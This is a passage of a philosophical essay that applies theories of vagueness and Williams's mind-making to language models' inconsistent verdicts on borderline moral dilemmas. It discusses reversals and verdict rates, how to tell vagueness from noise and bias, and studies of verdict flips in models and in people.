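On one view, Alpha would only keep track of what she had done and act as if Omega were Alpha, without believing it. Williams is attracted to a stronger view, which he calls mind-making, in which Alpha forms a real belief that Omega is Alpha, even though she knows her reasons didn't favour it over the opposite belief.

Mind-making also involves a resolution about the future. The man's drunken words may or may not have been a promise to vote for Mary. If he decides that they were, Williams thinks, he resolves to count similar words as a promise later. Picking one of two equally good cupcakes involves no such resolution, so he can pick the other kind tomorrow.

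One argument for mind-making comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga. The broker offers Alpha a few extra dollars to wait five minutes before choosing. She should surely wait, because she will have the same options later, plus the extra money. But if she expects to choose at random after waiting, she expects a 50% chance of choosing wrongly, whichever choice is wrong. Counting the extra dollars as 1, waiting is worth 56 if Omega is Alpha, compared with 100 for investing now. If Omega is someone else, waiting is worth −94, compared with −90 for refusing now. Waiting isn't best on either sharpening, so Caprice forbids it.

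Williams suggests that Alpha should assume she will choose rationally after waiting. If Omega is Alpha, the rational choice is to invest, and waiting is worth 101. If Omega is someone else, the rational choice is to refuse, and waiting is worth −89. On this assumption, waiting is best on both sharpenings. To be consistent, Alpha must also regard her past choices as rational, so she has to give up the sharpenings on which they were irrational, which amounts to making up her mind. Williams has another solution, in which each sharpening recommends a complete plan of action, and he doesn't want his whole theory to depend on mind-making.

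The theory still forbids tossing a coin. Suppose the broker pays Alpha the same few dollars to let a coin decide between investing and refusing. The toss is worth 56 or −94, just as waiting seemed to be, but now she has no later choice that she could assume to be rational. Williams therefore distinguishes choosing at random, which leaves the chooser with a judgement she has to stand by, from choosing to randomise. Someone who tosses a coin is trying to stay neutral, and has no judgement to guide her when the broker makes his second offer.

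Williams finds this difference "both intriguing and puzzling", because the chances of each outcome are the same. But it fits Chang's observation that a coin toss is the wrong way to settle a moral comparison. It also explains why Jack and Jill really disagree about Regina. If both have made up their minds, each thinks the other is mistaken.

### One judge or many?

Separate runs of a model use the same weights, the numbers learned in training, but they usually share no memory. Williams writes about people, so applying his theory to these runs is an inference.

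If each run is a separate judge, mind-making requires consistency only within a conversation. A model that permits the amputation for 1,000 lives should permit it again if the user repeats the question, unless it has found a reason to change its mind. A new conversation can end with the opposite verdict. Williams accepts this result for Alpha. Each duplicate makes a decision and sticks to it, but the duplicates differ from one another. Over many trials, the share who invest should match the share of sharpenings that favour investing.

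We have good reason to think of the runs as many judges. A resolution can guide only someone who has some record of it, and Tuesday's run has no record of Monday's. Different verdicts from the two runs therefore don't break a resolution, just as two surgeons who trained together don't break one when they later decide a borderline case differently.

But unlike the surgeons, the runs all use the same model, and a company offers them to the public as a single adviser. Their lack of memory is also partly a design choice. We would expect a man who knew he would forget each of his decisions by morning to write them down if he had a notebook. Judges do something similar when they follow earlier rulings by colleagues they have never met. If the runs are one judge, mind-making applies across conversations, and a model that alternates between verdicts keeps breaking its own resolutions.

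Shared weights and separate memories don't seem to settle how many judges there are. But we may not need to count them, because someone else can make a lasting resolution. A developer can choose how the model will treat a kind of case, and can use training or standing instructions to carry out that choice. Score a verdict +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and consider the developer's options for a borderline amputation:

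| Policy | Average score if permissible | Average score if impermissible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always permit | +1 | −1 |
| Always forbid | −1 | +1 |
| Permit in half of runs | 0 | 0 |

The mixed policy, which amounts to tossing a coin, isn't best on any sharpening, so by Williams's reasoning the developer may choose either fixed policy but not the mixed one. The developer might therefore be to blame for knowingly leaving the model to alternate, even if no individual run is blameworthy.

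Williams's theory rules out compromises like the mixed policy, which guarantees that half of the verdicts won't be false. In another of his examples, it is unsettled whether a patient is alive or dead. An expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and giving no treatment is best if the patient is dead. A cheap, mediocre treatment might be a reasonable hedge if the doctors were uncertain, but Williams's theory forbids it when the matter is unsettled, because it isn't best either way. Readers who find that too strict will also doubt the argument against the mixed policy.

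### Is a verdict rate near one half a failure?

Libert and colleagues consider a model unreliable and unpredictable if its verdict rate is 0.5, because chance then drives its choices. They don't require a model to take a stand on every dilemma, and they count one that always waits for a human as fully decisive. To raise a low decisiveness score, they propose sharpening the model's threshold or having it defer consistently.

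A model that followed Randomize perfectly would do badly on decisiveness. Suppose that over five levels of stakes, the share of sharpenings permitting an act is 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and that the model's verdict rates match these shares in every wording. It would score perfectly on stability and monotonicity but only 0.5 on decisiveness. Libert and colleagues designed their measures to avoid commitment to any moral theory, but the decisiveness measure is not neutral in the dispute about alternating.

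Whether they are right depends on what they think failed. If indeterminism is true and the case really is borderline, a rate of 0.5 doesn't show that any verdict was false, or that any run should have answered differently. If epistemicism is true, half of the verdicts were false, though a fixed answer might have been false every time.

As a policy, though, alternating is hard to defend on either view. Epistemicists can object that some fixed answer does at least as well in expectation. Williams's reasoning supports the objection that on every sharpening some fixed answer is better than alternating, although which answer is better varies between sharpenings. Indeterminists who accept that reasoning can therefore agree with Libert and colleagues that a near-even rate is a defect in a deployed model, even if a competent judge could have given each verdict. Alternating also makes the model unpredictable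 for anyone who relies on it, and it is unfair to give different answers to people in the same situation.

It is less clear that training can remove the defect. Libert and colleagues describe two possibilities that fit their results. A model may have an underlying policy that the wording of a question partly obscures, and training could bring it out. Or it may have no policy, only a tendency to respond to each wording in a particular way. In that case, they think, training the model's outputs can't solve the problem, and any remedy has to come from how people deploy it. Consistency would then have to come from something outside the model, such as a written rule for treating like cases alike that every run receives.

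## Does vagueness excuse verdicts that reverse as the benefit grows?

Suppose a model, in a single conversation, permits a surgeon to take a man's arm to save 900 people and then forbids her to take it to save 1,000. If both cases are borderline, an indeterminist can't show that either verdict is false, but the two still look wrong together.

The claim that a larger benefit justifies at least as much as a smaller one is a moral assumption, though a very weak one. It doesn't follow from any theory of vagueness alone, but on nearly every theory it still holds in the borderline region, where much else is unsettled.

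### How each theory rules out a reversal

Epistemicists hold that there is some number c, which nobody knows, such that the operation is permissible if it saves at least c people and impermissible otherwise. If so, a model that permits the operation when it saves 900 people but forbids it when it saves 1,000 has made a mistake, and we can tell this without knowing c. The second verdict is false if c is 900 or lower, the first is false if c is above 1,000, and both are false if c is in between.

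Indeterminists who use sharpenings can test the claim "if it is permissible to operate for 900 lives, it is permissible to operate for 1,000" on the four sharpenings from before, which have cutoffs at 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 lives. With the cutoff at 500, both operations are permissible. With the cutoff at 1,000, only the larger one is, and with the other two cutoffs neither is. The claim is true on all four sharpenings, so it is determinately true, even though it is unsettled whether either operation is permissible.

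This result would fail if a fifth sharpening permitted the operation for 900 lives but forbade it for 1,000. Such a sharpening could still get all the clear cases right, so it must be ruled out on other grounds. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), the philosopher Kit Fine argued that a theory of vagueness must respect certain links between borderline claims, which he called penumbral connections. For example, if Herbert is to be bald, then so is the man with fewer hairs, a link that the computer formalisation *Fine (1975)* restates. Similarly, we may call a blob on the border between pink and red either colour, but "the blob is pink and red" is false however we sharpen the two words. The same kind of link holds between 900 lives and 1,000, since if the operation is to be permitted for 900, then it is also to be permitted for 1,000.

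Linguists have their own reason for accepting this restriction. Kennedy explains in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* that several theories define "taller" in terms of "tall". In these theories, Kim is taller than Lee if some way of making "tall" precise counts Kim as tall and Lee as not tall. If another way counted Lee as tall and Kim as not tall, Lee would also be taller than Kim. The theories therefore include a "consistency constraint", under which no two ways of making "tall" precise may order a pair of people in opposite ways.

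Kennedy also points out that the comparative is precise even where the plain adjective is vague. If one person is 1.75 metres tall and another 1.745, we can call the first "the taller one" but not "the tall one". Likewise, the case for operating is clearly stronger if it would save 1,001 people than if it would save 1,000, although it would be absurd to tell the surgeon that only the first operation is permissible. Monotonicity relies on the comparison, so the vagueness of "permissible" doesn't make it vague.

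Degree theorists get a similar result. Every sharpening that permits the operation for 900 lives also permits it for 1,000, so the share of sharpenings that permit it can't fall. In the example it rises from a quarter to a half. Some degree theorists assign degrees of truth without using sharpenings. On their view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "John is bald" is truer than "Jo is bald" if John is balder. By the same reasoning, a stronger case for the operation can't make it less true that the operation is permissible.

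None of this brings back the sorites argument, because monotonicity, unlike tolerance, is compatible with a cutoff.

### Could both halves of a reversal be true?

Glut theorists count a claim as true if it holds on at least one sharpening, so for them the two verdicts in a reversal can both be true. "It is permissible to operate for 900" holds on the sharpening with the cutoff at 500, and "It is impermissible to operate for 1,000" holds on the two with cutoffs at 5,000 and 50,000.

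But the single claim "it is permissible for 900 and impermissible for 1,000" holds on none of the sharpenings, so these theorists reject it. They have to accept that two true claims can add up to an untrue one. They can therefore excuse each verdict separately but not someone who asserts both together. (Glut theories that use three-valued truth tables instead of sharpenings treat the combined claim as both true and false, which is about as close as any theory comes to excusing a reversal.)

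Some degree theories have a related problem, because they can make a conditional fully true and a counterexample to it nearly half true. Suppose the operation is permissible to degree 0.50 for 900 lives and 0.52 for 1,000. Then it is impermissible for 1,000 to degree 0.48. A standard rule gives "A and B" the degree of whichever part is less true, so it is true to degree 0.48 that the operation is permissible for 900 lives and impermissible for 1,000. But the usual rule for conditionals makes "if A, then B" fully true whenever B is at least as true as A, so "if it is permissible for 900, it is permissible for 1,000" is fully true.

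This seems to reflect a fault in the rule for "and" more than a fact about amputations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same rule makes "Donald is bald and it is not the case that he is bald" half true when Donald is borderline bald. Kit Fine objected to theories that extend the ordinary truth tables because they can't capture penumbral connections, the logical relations that hold between borderline claims. A degree theorist can avoid the problem by setting the whole claim's degree of truth to the share of sharpenings (ways of making its vague terms precise) on which it holds. A reversal holds on none of them, so its degree of truth is zero.

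The model's verdicts are also hard to defend by saying that it used one sharpening for 900 lives and a different one for 1,000. People do switch between senses of an ambiguous word in one sentence, as in David Lewis's example "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank". But if we could sharpen a vague word differently each time it occurred, even "either this signature is an autograph or it is not" could be false, since the signature might fail a strict standard in the first half and pass a lax one in the second.

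Two speakers, though, can use different sharpenings. If one surgeon draws the line at 850 lives and another at 1,100, the first can permit the operation for 900 and the second can forbid it for 1,000 without either being inconsistent. If separate runs of a model count as separate judges, then for an indeterminist a reversal between two runs is no worse than a flip between them. This does not excuse a reversal within one run, because the same judge has given both verdicts.

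### The same rates from two processes

Verdict rates can't tell us which kind of reversal a model produces. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model permits the amputation at these rates:

| Lives saved | 600 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate of permitting | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Suppose the model decides by rolling a ten-sided die. It permits the operation for 600 lives on a roll of 1, for 1,000 lives on 3 or less, for 3,000 on 5 or less, for 10,000 on 7 or less and for 40,000 on 9 or less. It could roll again for each case, making the verdicts independent, or roll once at the start of a run and use that number for all five cases. Rolling once amounts to choosing a single cutoff for the run, so a roll of 4 would forbid the first two operations and permit the other three.

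The five verdicts can form 32 patterns, and only six contain no reversal. With independent rolls, the probability of a pattern is the product of the probabilities of its five verdicts. For instance, the probability of forbidding the first two operations and permitting the rest is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.198.

| Pattern of verdicts | A new roll for each case | One roll per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
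| Permit all five | 0.9% | 10% |
| Forbid one, then permit four | 8.5% | 20% |
| Forbid two, then permit three | 19.8% | 20% |
| Forbid three, then permit two | 19.8% | 20% |
| Forbid four, then permit one | 8.5% | 20% |
| Forbid all five | 0.9% | 10% |
| Any pattern with a reversal | 41.4% | 0% |

So a model that decides each case separately reverses in about 41% of runs through the series, while a model that keeps one cutoff never does. The two models still have identical rates, so they get the same scores on the measures that Libert and colleagues use, which depend only on the rates: a perfect 1 for monotonicity and 0.32 for decisiveness.

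Smooth curves of the kind Borel proposed have the same limitation. Égré derives one for "tall" in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and it is the same whether a speaker draws a new threshold for each person she judges or keeps one threshold for everybody in the room.

The consistent model can reach its verdicts without a cutoff fixed in advance. It could take the cases in order and permit the first operation 10% of the time. Once it permits one, it permits all the larger ones. If it has forbidden every operation so far, it permits the second with a probability of 22%, the third with 29%, the fourth with 40% and the fifth with 67%. These probabilities reproduce the rates in the table, from 0.1 to 0.9, without any reversals. This is roughly how Williams's mind-making would work here, since each verdict rules out the sharpenings that conflict with it.

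### Putting the whole series in one conversation

To distinguish the two processes, researchers have to see which verdicts occur together. Asking about each case in a fresh conversation can't show this, however many times they ask. A model that picks a cutoff at random once per conversation would pick five times over five conversations. Reversals would then appear in 41% of the series assembled from its answers, the same rate as for a model with no cutoff.

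In a better test, the researchers would ask about all five cases in one conversation, one at a time, and record the whole pattern of answers. They would then repeat this in new conversations. They wouldn't need very many to detect a difference as large as the one in the example. If the verdicts were independent, the chance of seeing no reversals in ten conversations would be about one in 200.

They could also compare neighbouring cases by measuring how often the model permits the operation for 3,000 lives in the conversations where it permits it for 1,000. The rate would be 50% if the verdicts are independent and 100% if the model keeps one cutoff. A real model might well fall in between, for example because it is usually but not always consistent with its earlier answers.

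A good result would show that the model doesn't contradict itself within one conversation, which is what an indeterminist can reasonably demand. It wouldn't show that the model has a settled view about amputations or will use the same cutoff in the next conversation, because a model that sees its earlier answers can avoid reversals just by reading them. The researchers should also compare the rates with those from separate conversations. If the model permits the operation for 3,000 lives in half of the separate conversations but in only a fifth of the combined ones, the earlier questions have changed its behaviour.

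Presenting the cases in order of increasing benefit makes the right pattern easy to spot, so some conversations should use descending or random order, with unrelated questions in between.

### When the cutoff moves during the conversation

Contextualists about vagueness have the view most likely to excuse a reversal within one conversation. They think that what a vague word applies to can shift as people talk, even if the facts and the topic stay the same. If the cutoff was below 900 when the model permitted the first operation and above 1,000 when it forbade the second, each verdict may have been correct when the model gave it.

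Contextualists, however, don't let the cutoff move freely. In *Higher-Order Vagueness* (2003), the philosopher Scott Soames says that when a speaker applies a word to a borderline case and the other people in the conversation go along with it, the word then applies, in that conversation, to that case and to everything sufficiently similar. So if a model permits the operation for 900 lives and the user accepts this, "permissible" should now cover 1,000 as well. Shapiro also thinks that what a word applies to changes over the course of a conversation, and that a borderline judgement can be true because a speaker makes it, provided the audience doesn't resist, as a user does by replying "but you said 900 was enough".

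The cutoff can move because speakers can take back earlier judgements. The philosopher Hans Kamp, who founded contextualism about vagueness, holds that the context consists of the sentences a speaker has already accepted, and that a new judgement puts pressure on her to adjust the old ones. Raffman builds on this idea. She thinks that when a speaker on a forced march switches from "blue" to "green", the speaker also becomes disposed to call the previous few patches green, although she called them blue a moment ago. Raffman calls this a backward spread.

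Suppose a model works down the series from 5,000 lives. It permits the operation for 1,100 and for 1,000, then forbids it for 900. When the user asks about 1,100 again, the model forbids that too. The transcript now contains a permission for 1,000 lives and a prohibition for 1,100, but these amount to a reversal only if the model would still permit the operation for 1,000. If it would now forbid that as well, it had a single cutoff at each moment, which moved from below 1,000 to above 1,100.

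Contextualism could excuse a model that permits the operation to save 1,000 lives and then forbids it for 1,100, but only if the model doesn't hold both verdicts at once. We can check by asking about 1,000 lives again. If the model withdraws its permission, it has moved its cutoff, but if it still permits the operation for 1,000 while forbidding it for 1,100, it has contradicted itself.

Contextualists also give us no reason to expect a verdict to reverse as the benefit steadily grows. Raffman expects a speaker who has switched categories to stay in the new one for as long as she can, so a model that permits the operation for 900 lives should be especially likely to permit it for 1,000. Delia Graff Fara, who thinks vague words have sharp boundaries that shift with our interests, would expect the same. In one of her examples, someone choosing a cherry tree for the yard is considering two trees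 of nearly the same height. Telling them apart isn't worth the effort, so while she is considering both she treats them alike, and if one counts as tall, so does the other.

Jason Stanley objected to versions of contextualism on which vague words work like "now" or "here". In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", both halves have to be about the same time, because the word "now" occurs only once. If vague words worked the same way, a sorites argument phrased with "and that one is too" would keep the meaning fixed throughout the series. Raffman replies that vague words don't work like "now", since we can say "that elephant is big, and so is that flea" even though the standard for "big" changes between the elephant and the flea.

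Another version of the test uses Stanley's trick. If the model is asked "For which of these five numbers of lives is the operation permissible?", the word "permissible" occurs only once for all five. Raffman's reply is less convincing here, since the standard in her example changes because elephants are compared with elephants and fleas with fleas, and nothing similar happens between 900 lives and 1,000. If a model answers "900 and 3,000, but not 1,000", a change of context can't easily excuse the answer.

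R. M. Sainsbury suggested that presenting the cases in an apparently random order would also stop the context from shifting. Similar cases then never come one after the other, so a listener without an extraordinary memory will feel no pressure to adjust her standard. A language model with access to the whole conversation has something like an extraordinary memory, so it is reasonable to expect its verdicts to stay consistent even when the order is random, though this would be a lot to ask of a person.

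Not everyone accepts that the context shifts. Rosanna Keefe has criticised all accounts on which it does, and Shapiro, in *Vagueness and Context*, replies that she conceives of context too narrowly. Sweeney proposes a contextualism that doesn't introduce shifts just to solve the paradox. On this view, vagueness consists in what speakers are permitted to say within a context. A model might then be free to stop at any of several places in the series, but a moving cutoff could no longer explain away a reversal.

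Critics also complain that Raffman's theory is about the psychology of people on a forced march and doesn't address the sorites argument itself. This is a serious objection to the theory as a solution to the paradox, but it matters much less here, because we want to assess verdicts given one after another.

### What happens when people go through a series

Experiments on people show that the order of cases affects where they switch, although the direction of the effect varies between experiments. Raffman predicted an effect called hysteresis, in which people keep applying a category longer than they otherwise would. In Amputations, someone with this tendency might keep forbidding the operation up to 5,000 lives as the number rises, and keep permitting it down to 800 as the number falls. Raffman and two psychologists ran an experiment that confirmed her prediction.

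Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, looked for the same effect with coloured squares on the border between green and blue or between yellow and orange. They mainly found the opposite effect, enhanced contrast, in which people gave up the initial category earlier than expected, as if each new square stood out against the ones before it. This appeared in two different tasks. In *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* (2017), Raffman reports both hysteresis and enhanced contrast in the way ordinary speakers apply vague words. Her experiment varied only the order in which people judged the colours, and kept the colours and lighting the same.

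Neither effect is a reversal in the sense that matters here. Someone who switches from prohibition to permission at 5,000 lives as the number rises, and back at 800 as it falls, may switch only once in each direction. A researcher who pooled the two series would find a prohibition at 4,000 lives and a permission at 900, but the person never held both verdicts at the same time. The same would be true of a model. Researchers who run a series in both directions should therefore check each direction for reversals before combining the results.

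Raffman suspects that vague words couldn't apply to things that change continuously, as colours do, without order effects of this kind. If so, a cutoff that depends somewhat on the order of the questions is a normal part of using such words, and a model that has one isn't necessarily malfunctioning. But order effects matter more in decisions about amputation than in naming colours. Nobody is harmed if a bluish square counts as green when the series runs from green to blue and as blue when it runs back. A patient might fairly object if the surgeon's permission to take his arm depended on which hypothetical case she had considered first.

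### When all else is not equal

Sometimes a verdict should change back as the benefit grows, because something other than the size of the benefit has also changed. This could happen even if "permissible" were perfectly precise, so vagueness doesn't explain it. Libert and colleagues restrict their rule to a single scale to avoid trade-offs between different values, since people disagree about how to weigh those values against each other.

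Sometimes a larger amount changes what kind of act it is. Suppose a clinic pays volunteers to take part in a slightly risky drug trial. Paying them $5 for a week of their time looks exploitative, and $1,000 looks fair. But a desperate person might not realistically be able to refuse $500,000, and many people would consider it wrong to offer that much. A model that forbids the first payment, permits the second and forbids the third has reversed its verdict, and it may be right all three times. This series has two cutoffs, and both could be vague.

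In Libert and colleagues' experiment, the upgrade also becomes a different kind of offer as the price rises, but a consistent model still needs to switch only once. If the series had started with prices so low that the upgrade was obviously a trap, a sensible model might have switched twice.

A larger benefit can also bring in a second value that counts against intervening. In one version of the chemical leak case, a bigger leak means higher pressure in the pipe, so entering the code is more likely to cause an explosion. As the leak grows, the model could prevent more harm but could also cause more. It might reasonably intervene when the leak is small and wait for a manager when the leak is large. Because no single dimension determines the verdict, the cases don't form a sorites series. Kennedy similarly thinks it is less clear that the comparative is precise for words like "good" and "clever",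 which depend on several dimensions.

This kind of explanation needs evidence, because it is easy to invent. In the financial dilemma, Llama 3.3 was more willing to disclose the data policy when the data were trivial and more likely to deflect when they were sensitive, while the other models did the opposite. One could argue that the official wording matters more when the stakes are high. But the model's monotonicity score was only 0.57, and its answers varied widely with the wording and from run to run. Libert and colleagues conclude that the model was unstable, not that it had a coherent reason.

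Finally, a larger benefit can make the story harder to believe. A model might assign a 50% chance to the claim that removing a man's arm will save 1,000 people, so the expected benefit is 500 lives. If the claim is instead that the operation will save a billion people, the model might put the chance at one in ten million, which lowers the expected benefit to 100 lives. Permitting the first operation and refusing the second would be consistent, because the second has a lower expected benefit.

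Disbelief can excuse the reversal when a model acts on a report that could be false, but not in a thought experiment where it is told to take the numbers as given. A model may not fully obey that instruction, so researchers can check by asking how likely it thinks the promised benefit is in each story. If it finds both stories equally credible and still refuses only the one with more lives at stake, disbelief doesn't explain the reversal.

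## How can vagueness be told apart from noise and bias?

Suppose that in 55 of 100 runs, a model permits the amputation to save 1,000 lives. The verdicts may be split because the case is borderline, which could excuse the inconsistency. Noise or bias could also cause the split, but neither would excuse it. Noise is random variation unrelated to how hard the case is, while bias occurs when something morally irrelevant, such as the order of the two options, pushes verdicts one way.

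The defence from vagueness makes four predictions about such a model:

- Its flips gather near the threshold.
- Its verdicts on clear cases stay fixed.
- Morally irrelevant changes in wording don't push its verdicts in one direction.
- It can say that a case is borderline, if the question allows that answer.

A good test for vagueness needs a way to identify borderline cases that doesn't depend on the model's verdicts. Finding that verdicts flip mostly where the model's verdict rate is near 50% isn't enough, because random sampling produces that pattern whether or not a case is borderline. Bias produces it too. For example, a bias that adds ten percentage points to every rate changes the majority verdict only where the rate was between 40% and 50%.

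### Uncertain cases flip more often

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. For 200 of the dilemmas, they asked each model the same question 15 times. They used 14 of the answers to measure the model's uncertainty, then checked how often its verdict on an altered version of the story differed from the remaining answer. This kept a single odd answer from counting both as uncertainty and as a flip.

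Their measure of uncertainty is normalised entropy. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of runs that give each of the five verdicts,

NE = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5.

Entropy is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common. According to the fitted curves, altering the story flipped 15 to 25% of verdicts at an entropy of 0.05, depending on the model, and 35 to 55% at 0.4. Cases whose verdicts varied more across repeated runs were thus about twice as likely to flip.

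A rough calculation makes this much weaker evidence for the defence than it appears. Each altered story gets a fresh run, so its verdict would sometimes differ even if the alteration had no effect. If only two verdicts compete, an entropy of 0.4 means a split of about 65 to 35, and two runs of the *unaltered* story would disagree about 45% of the time, which is roughly how often the altered stories flipped. At an entropy of 0.05, repetition alone would flip the verdict about 3% of the time, but the altered stories flipped 15 to 25% of the time. So the alterations seem to have made the most difference where the model's verdicts had been nearly unanimous. Some alterations added information that may reasonably change a verdict, such as that most people thought the narrator had overreacted.

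Repeating the same prompt can miss much of a model's instability. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the four models, giving the same verdict in all three runs on 96% of the dilemmas. But when the researchers moved their instructions from the user's message to the system message, which holds a model's standing instructions, 39% of its verdicts on a sample of 100 stories changed, even though the stories were the same.

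### How often people change their answers

The best evidence that flips are more common near a threshold comes from research on people. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including the years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

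The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, using only the comparisons that did not repeat. From these weights they calculated how close each repeated comparison was to that person's decision boundary. The closer it was, the more often the person's answer changed. This result isn't circular, because the boundary estimates don't use the answers to the repeated comparisons.

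The 4 to 13% that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for models is the share of dilemmas on which at least one of three runs differed, so it can't be compared directly with the 6 to 20% for people. Someone who departs from their usual answer with probability d would answer inconsistently across three trials with probability 3d(1 − d), which is 17% for d = 0.06 and 48% for d = 0.2. By this standard the models were more consistent than people, although the kidney comparisons people judged may have been harder than the quarrels the models judged.

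Human flipping isn't automatically excusable either, so knowing how much of it is normal doesn't establish how much is acceptable. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on the stability of their answers and on the stability of the weights behind them. They found 55 people whose answers were unstable although their weights were fairly steady, which looks like noise around a settled view. For another 153, both were unstable. These people may have been reconsidering what matters or may just have been tired, and we can't tell which from a record of their choices.

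Newer models flip even less on repetition. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, three times with reasoning on and three times with it off. In each setting, each model's verdict varied on at most seven scenarios. With reasoning off, the models disagreed on 21 scenarios, including torture to stop a ticking bomb and gene editing of embryos. Each model must have given the same verdict all three times on at least 14 of those 21.

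So a steady verdict doesn't mean that the case is clear. This is consistent with the defence, under which a competent judge *may* go either way on a borderline case but need not do both. But a tester can't find the borderline cases just by looking for verdicts that flip.

### Flips by models that had made up their minds

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, introduced a measure called boundary mass, which counts the cases that a model was undecided about before anyone altered them. If p is the rate at which a model breaks a moral rule in a given scenario,

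boundary mass = the share of scenarios in which p is within δ of 0.5.

With δ = 0.1, it counts the scenarios with rates between 40% and 60%.

Their 302 dilemmas set a moral rule against a reason to break it. In one, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. The researchers collected 60 answers per dilemma from each of 22 models, using three question formats, both orders of the options and ten repeats. Then they added a kind of detail known to affect human judgement. They spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, described the victims' distress, or changed the hostages to "your family". They counted a flip when the model's more frequent choice changed.

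Models with a higher boundary mass flipped more. Most of the average shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule, which is enough to overturn the majority only in scenarios already close to an even split. A model with many such scenarios will therefore flip often even if it is no more sensitive to context than other models.

Boundary mass also shows when indecision fails to explain a model's flips. A scenario outside the band has to move by more than ten points to flip. If a model's boundary mass is 5% and its flip rate on the same scenarios is 15%, at least 10% of the scenarios must have moved that far. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had a low boundary mass and a high flip rate, so indecision doesn't account for most of their flips. Sauter and Schirmer think these models had firm priorities and changed them in response to the new detail.

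They may be right, because many people consider the details relevant. The 132 people in their survey also shifted towards breaking the rule, most strongly when the victim was someone close to them. But the experiment had no control in which the added detail was irrelevant, so we can't rule out that almost any extra sentence would have moved the verdicts.

A high boundary mass isn't proof of borderline cases either, because position bias and refusals can both look like indecision. A model that always chose the option listed first would have a rate of exactly 0.5 in every scenario, since each option comes first half the time. If a model gave no valid answer in a question format, the researchers set its rate for that format to 0.5.

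*ABHBench* (2026) scores sensitivity to the order of the options separately from certainty. All the models it tested scored above 0.9 for robustness to order, but o3-mini and Mistral Small 3.2 made nearly random decisions in critical moral scenarios. Those two models were probably not just favouring options by their place in the list, though the scores don't show whether the scenarios were borderline.

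### When flips mostly go one way

If a case is borderline and a change in wording is irrelevant, the change should be as likely to flip the verdict in one direction as in the other. This was roughly true of the small edits that van Nuenen and Sachdeva made, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather. But retelling the story in the third person moved verdicts in one direction, away from blaming one party and towards blaming everyone or no one.

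Changing how the researchers asked for the verdict produced the strongest lean. Models switched from blaming the narrator to clearing them 1,715 times, and from clearing to blaming only 395 times. The researchers had chosen a sample in which GPT-4.1 initially blamed the narrator half the time, so an excess of blamed narrators is unlikely to explain this. However, one of the changes was to give models the story without asking for a verdict. Models then tended to offer support and practical advice, and the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Part of the lean may therefore come from models no longer answering the same question.

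*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found a different asymmetry. In one of its dilemmas, your manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise. The researchers varied the cost of honesty from $1,000 to $100,000 and asked several models which option to take. When they reworded the dilemma or had the model reason about it again from scratch, recommendations to deceive flipped far more often than recommendations to be honest. They conclude that deception is "metastable", meaning that a small disturbance is enough to dislodge it.

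One might take this as evidence that something pushes the models towards honesty. But a difference in flip *rates* doesn't show that. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer without reasoning. Imagine 1,000 dilemmas, in each of which a model recommends honesty in 80% of runs:

| First run | Number | Flip on the second run | Share that flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
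| Honest | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Deceptive | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The deceptive answers flip four times as often as the honest ones, but the same number of answers move in each direction, and nothing has pushed the model either way. Equal numbers are expected whenever a model answers the same prompt twice in separate runs, because "honest, then deceptive" is as likely as "deceptive, then honest". Detecting a push therefore requires comparing the number of flips in each direction rather than the flip rates.

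The asymmetry does show that the models' deceptive answers were less settled than their honest ones, but this is compatible with vagueness. Suppose a model starts to recommend deception when honesty would cost about $80,000. All its deceptive answers will come from the top of the scale, fairly near the threshold, while its honest answers will include many $1,000 cases far from it. The deceptive answers would flip more often just because they are closer to the threshold. To rule out this explanation, one would have to compare honest and deceptive answers at the same distance from the threshold.

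Some of Yuan and colleagues' other results are harder to explain in this way. Models were more likely to recommend deception when it was the last option listed, which is plainly a bias. The dilemmas where reasoning changed a model's answer from deception to honesty also mostly differed between models, with an average overlap of only 17%. If the answers had changed because the dilemmas were borderline, we would expect more overlap, unless the models' thresholds are far apart.

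*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) has a better test of direction because it counts switches. In 264 scenarios where following a stated rule would harm someone, the model GPT-OSS-20B chose an action immediately and then chose again after reasoning. It switched directly from one action to the other 44 times, and 42 of these switches were towards following the rule. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of 42 or more switches towards the rule would be about 6 in 100 billion.

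Reasoning clearly pushed this model towards the rule. It is less clear whether that was a bias, since reasoning is supposed to change people's minds and isn't an irrelevant detail like the order of the options. The study's author checked ten of the scenarios by hand and chose to break the rule in nine.

### "Humility" or a bug?

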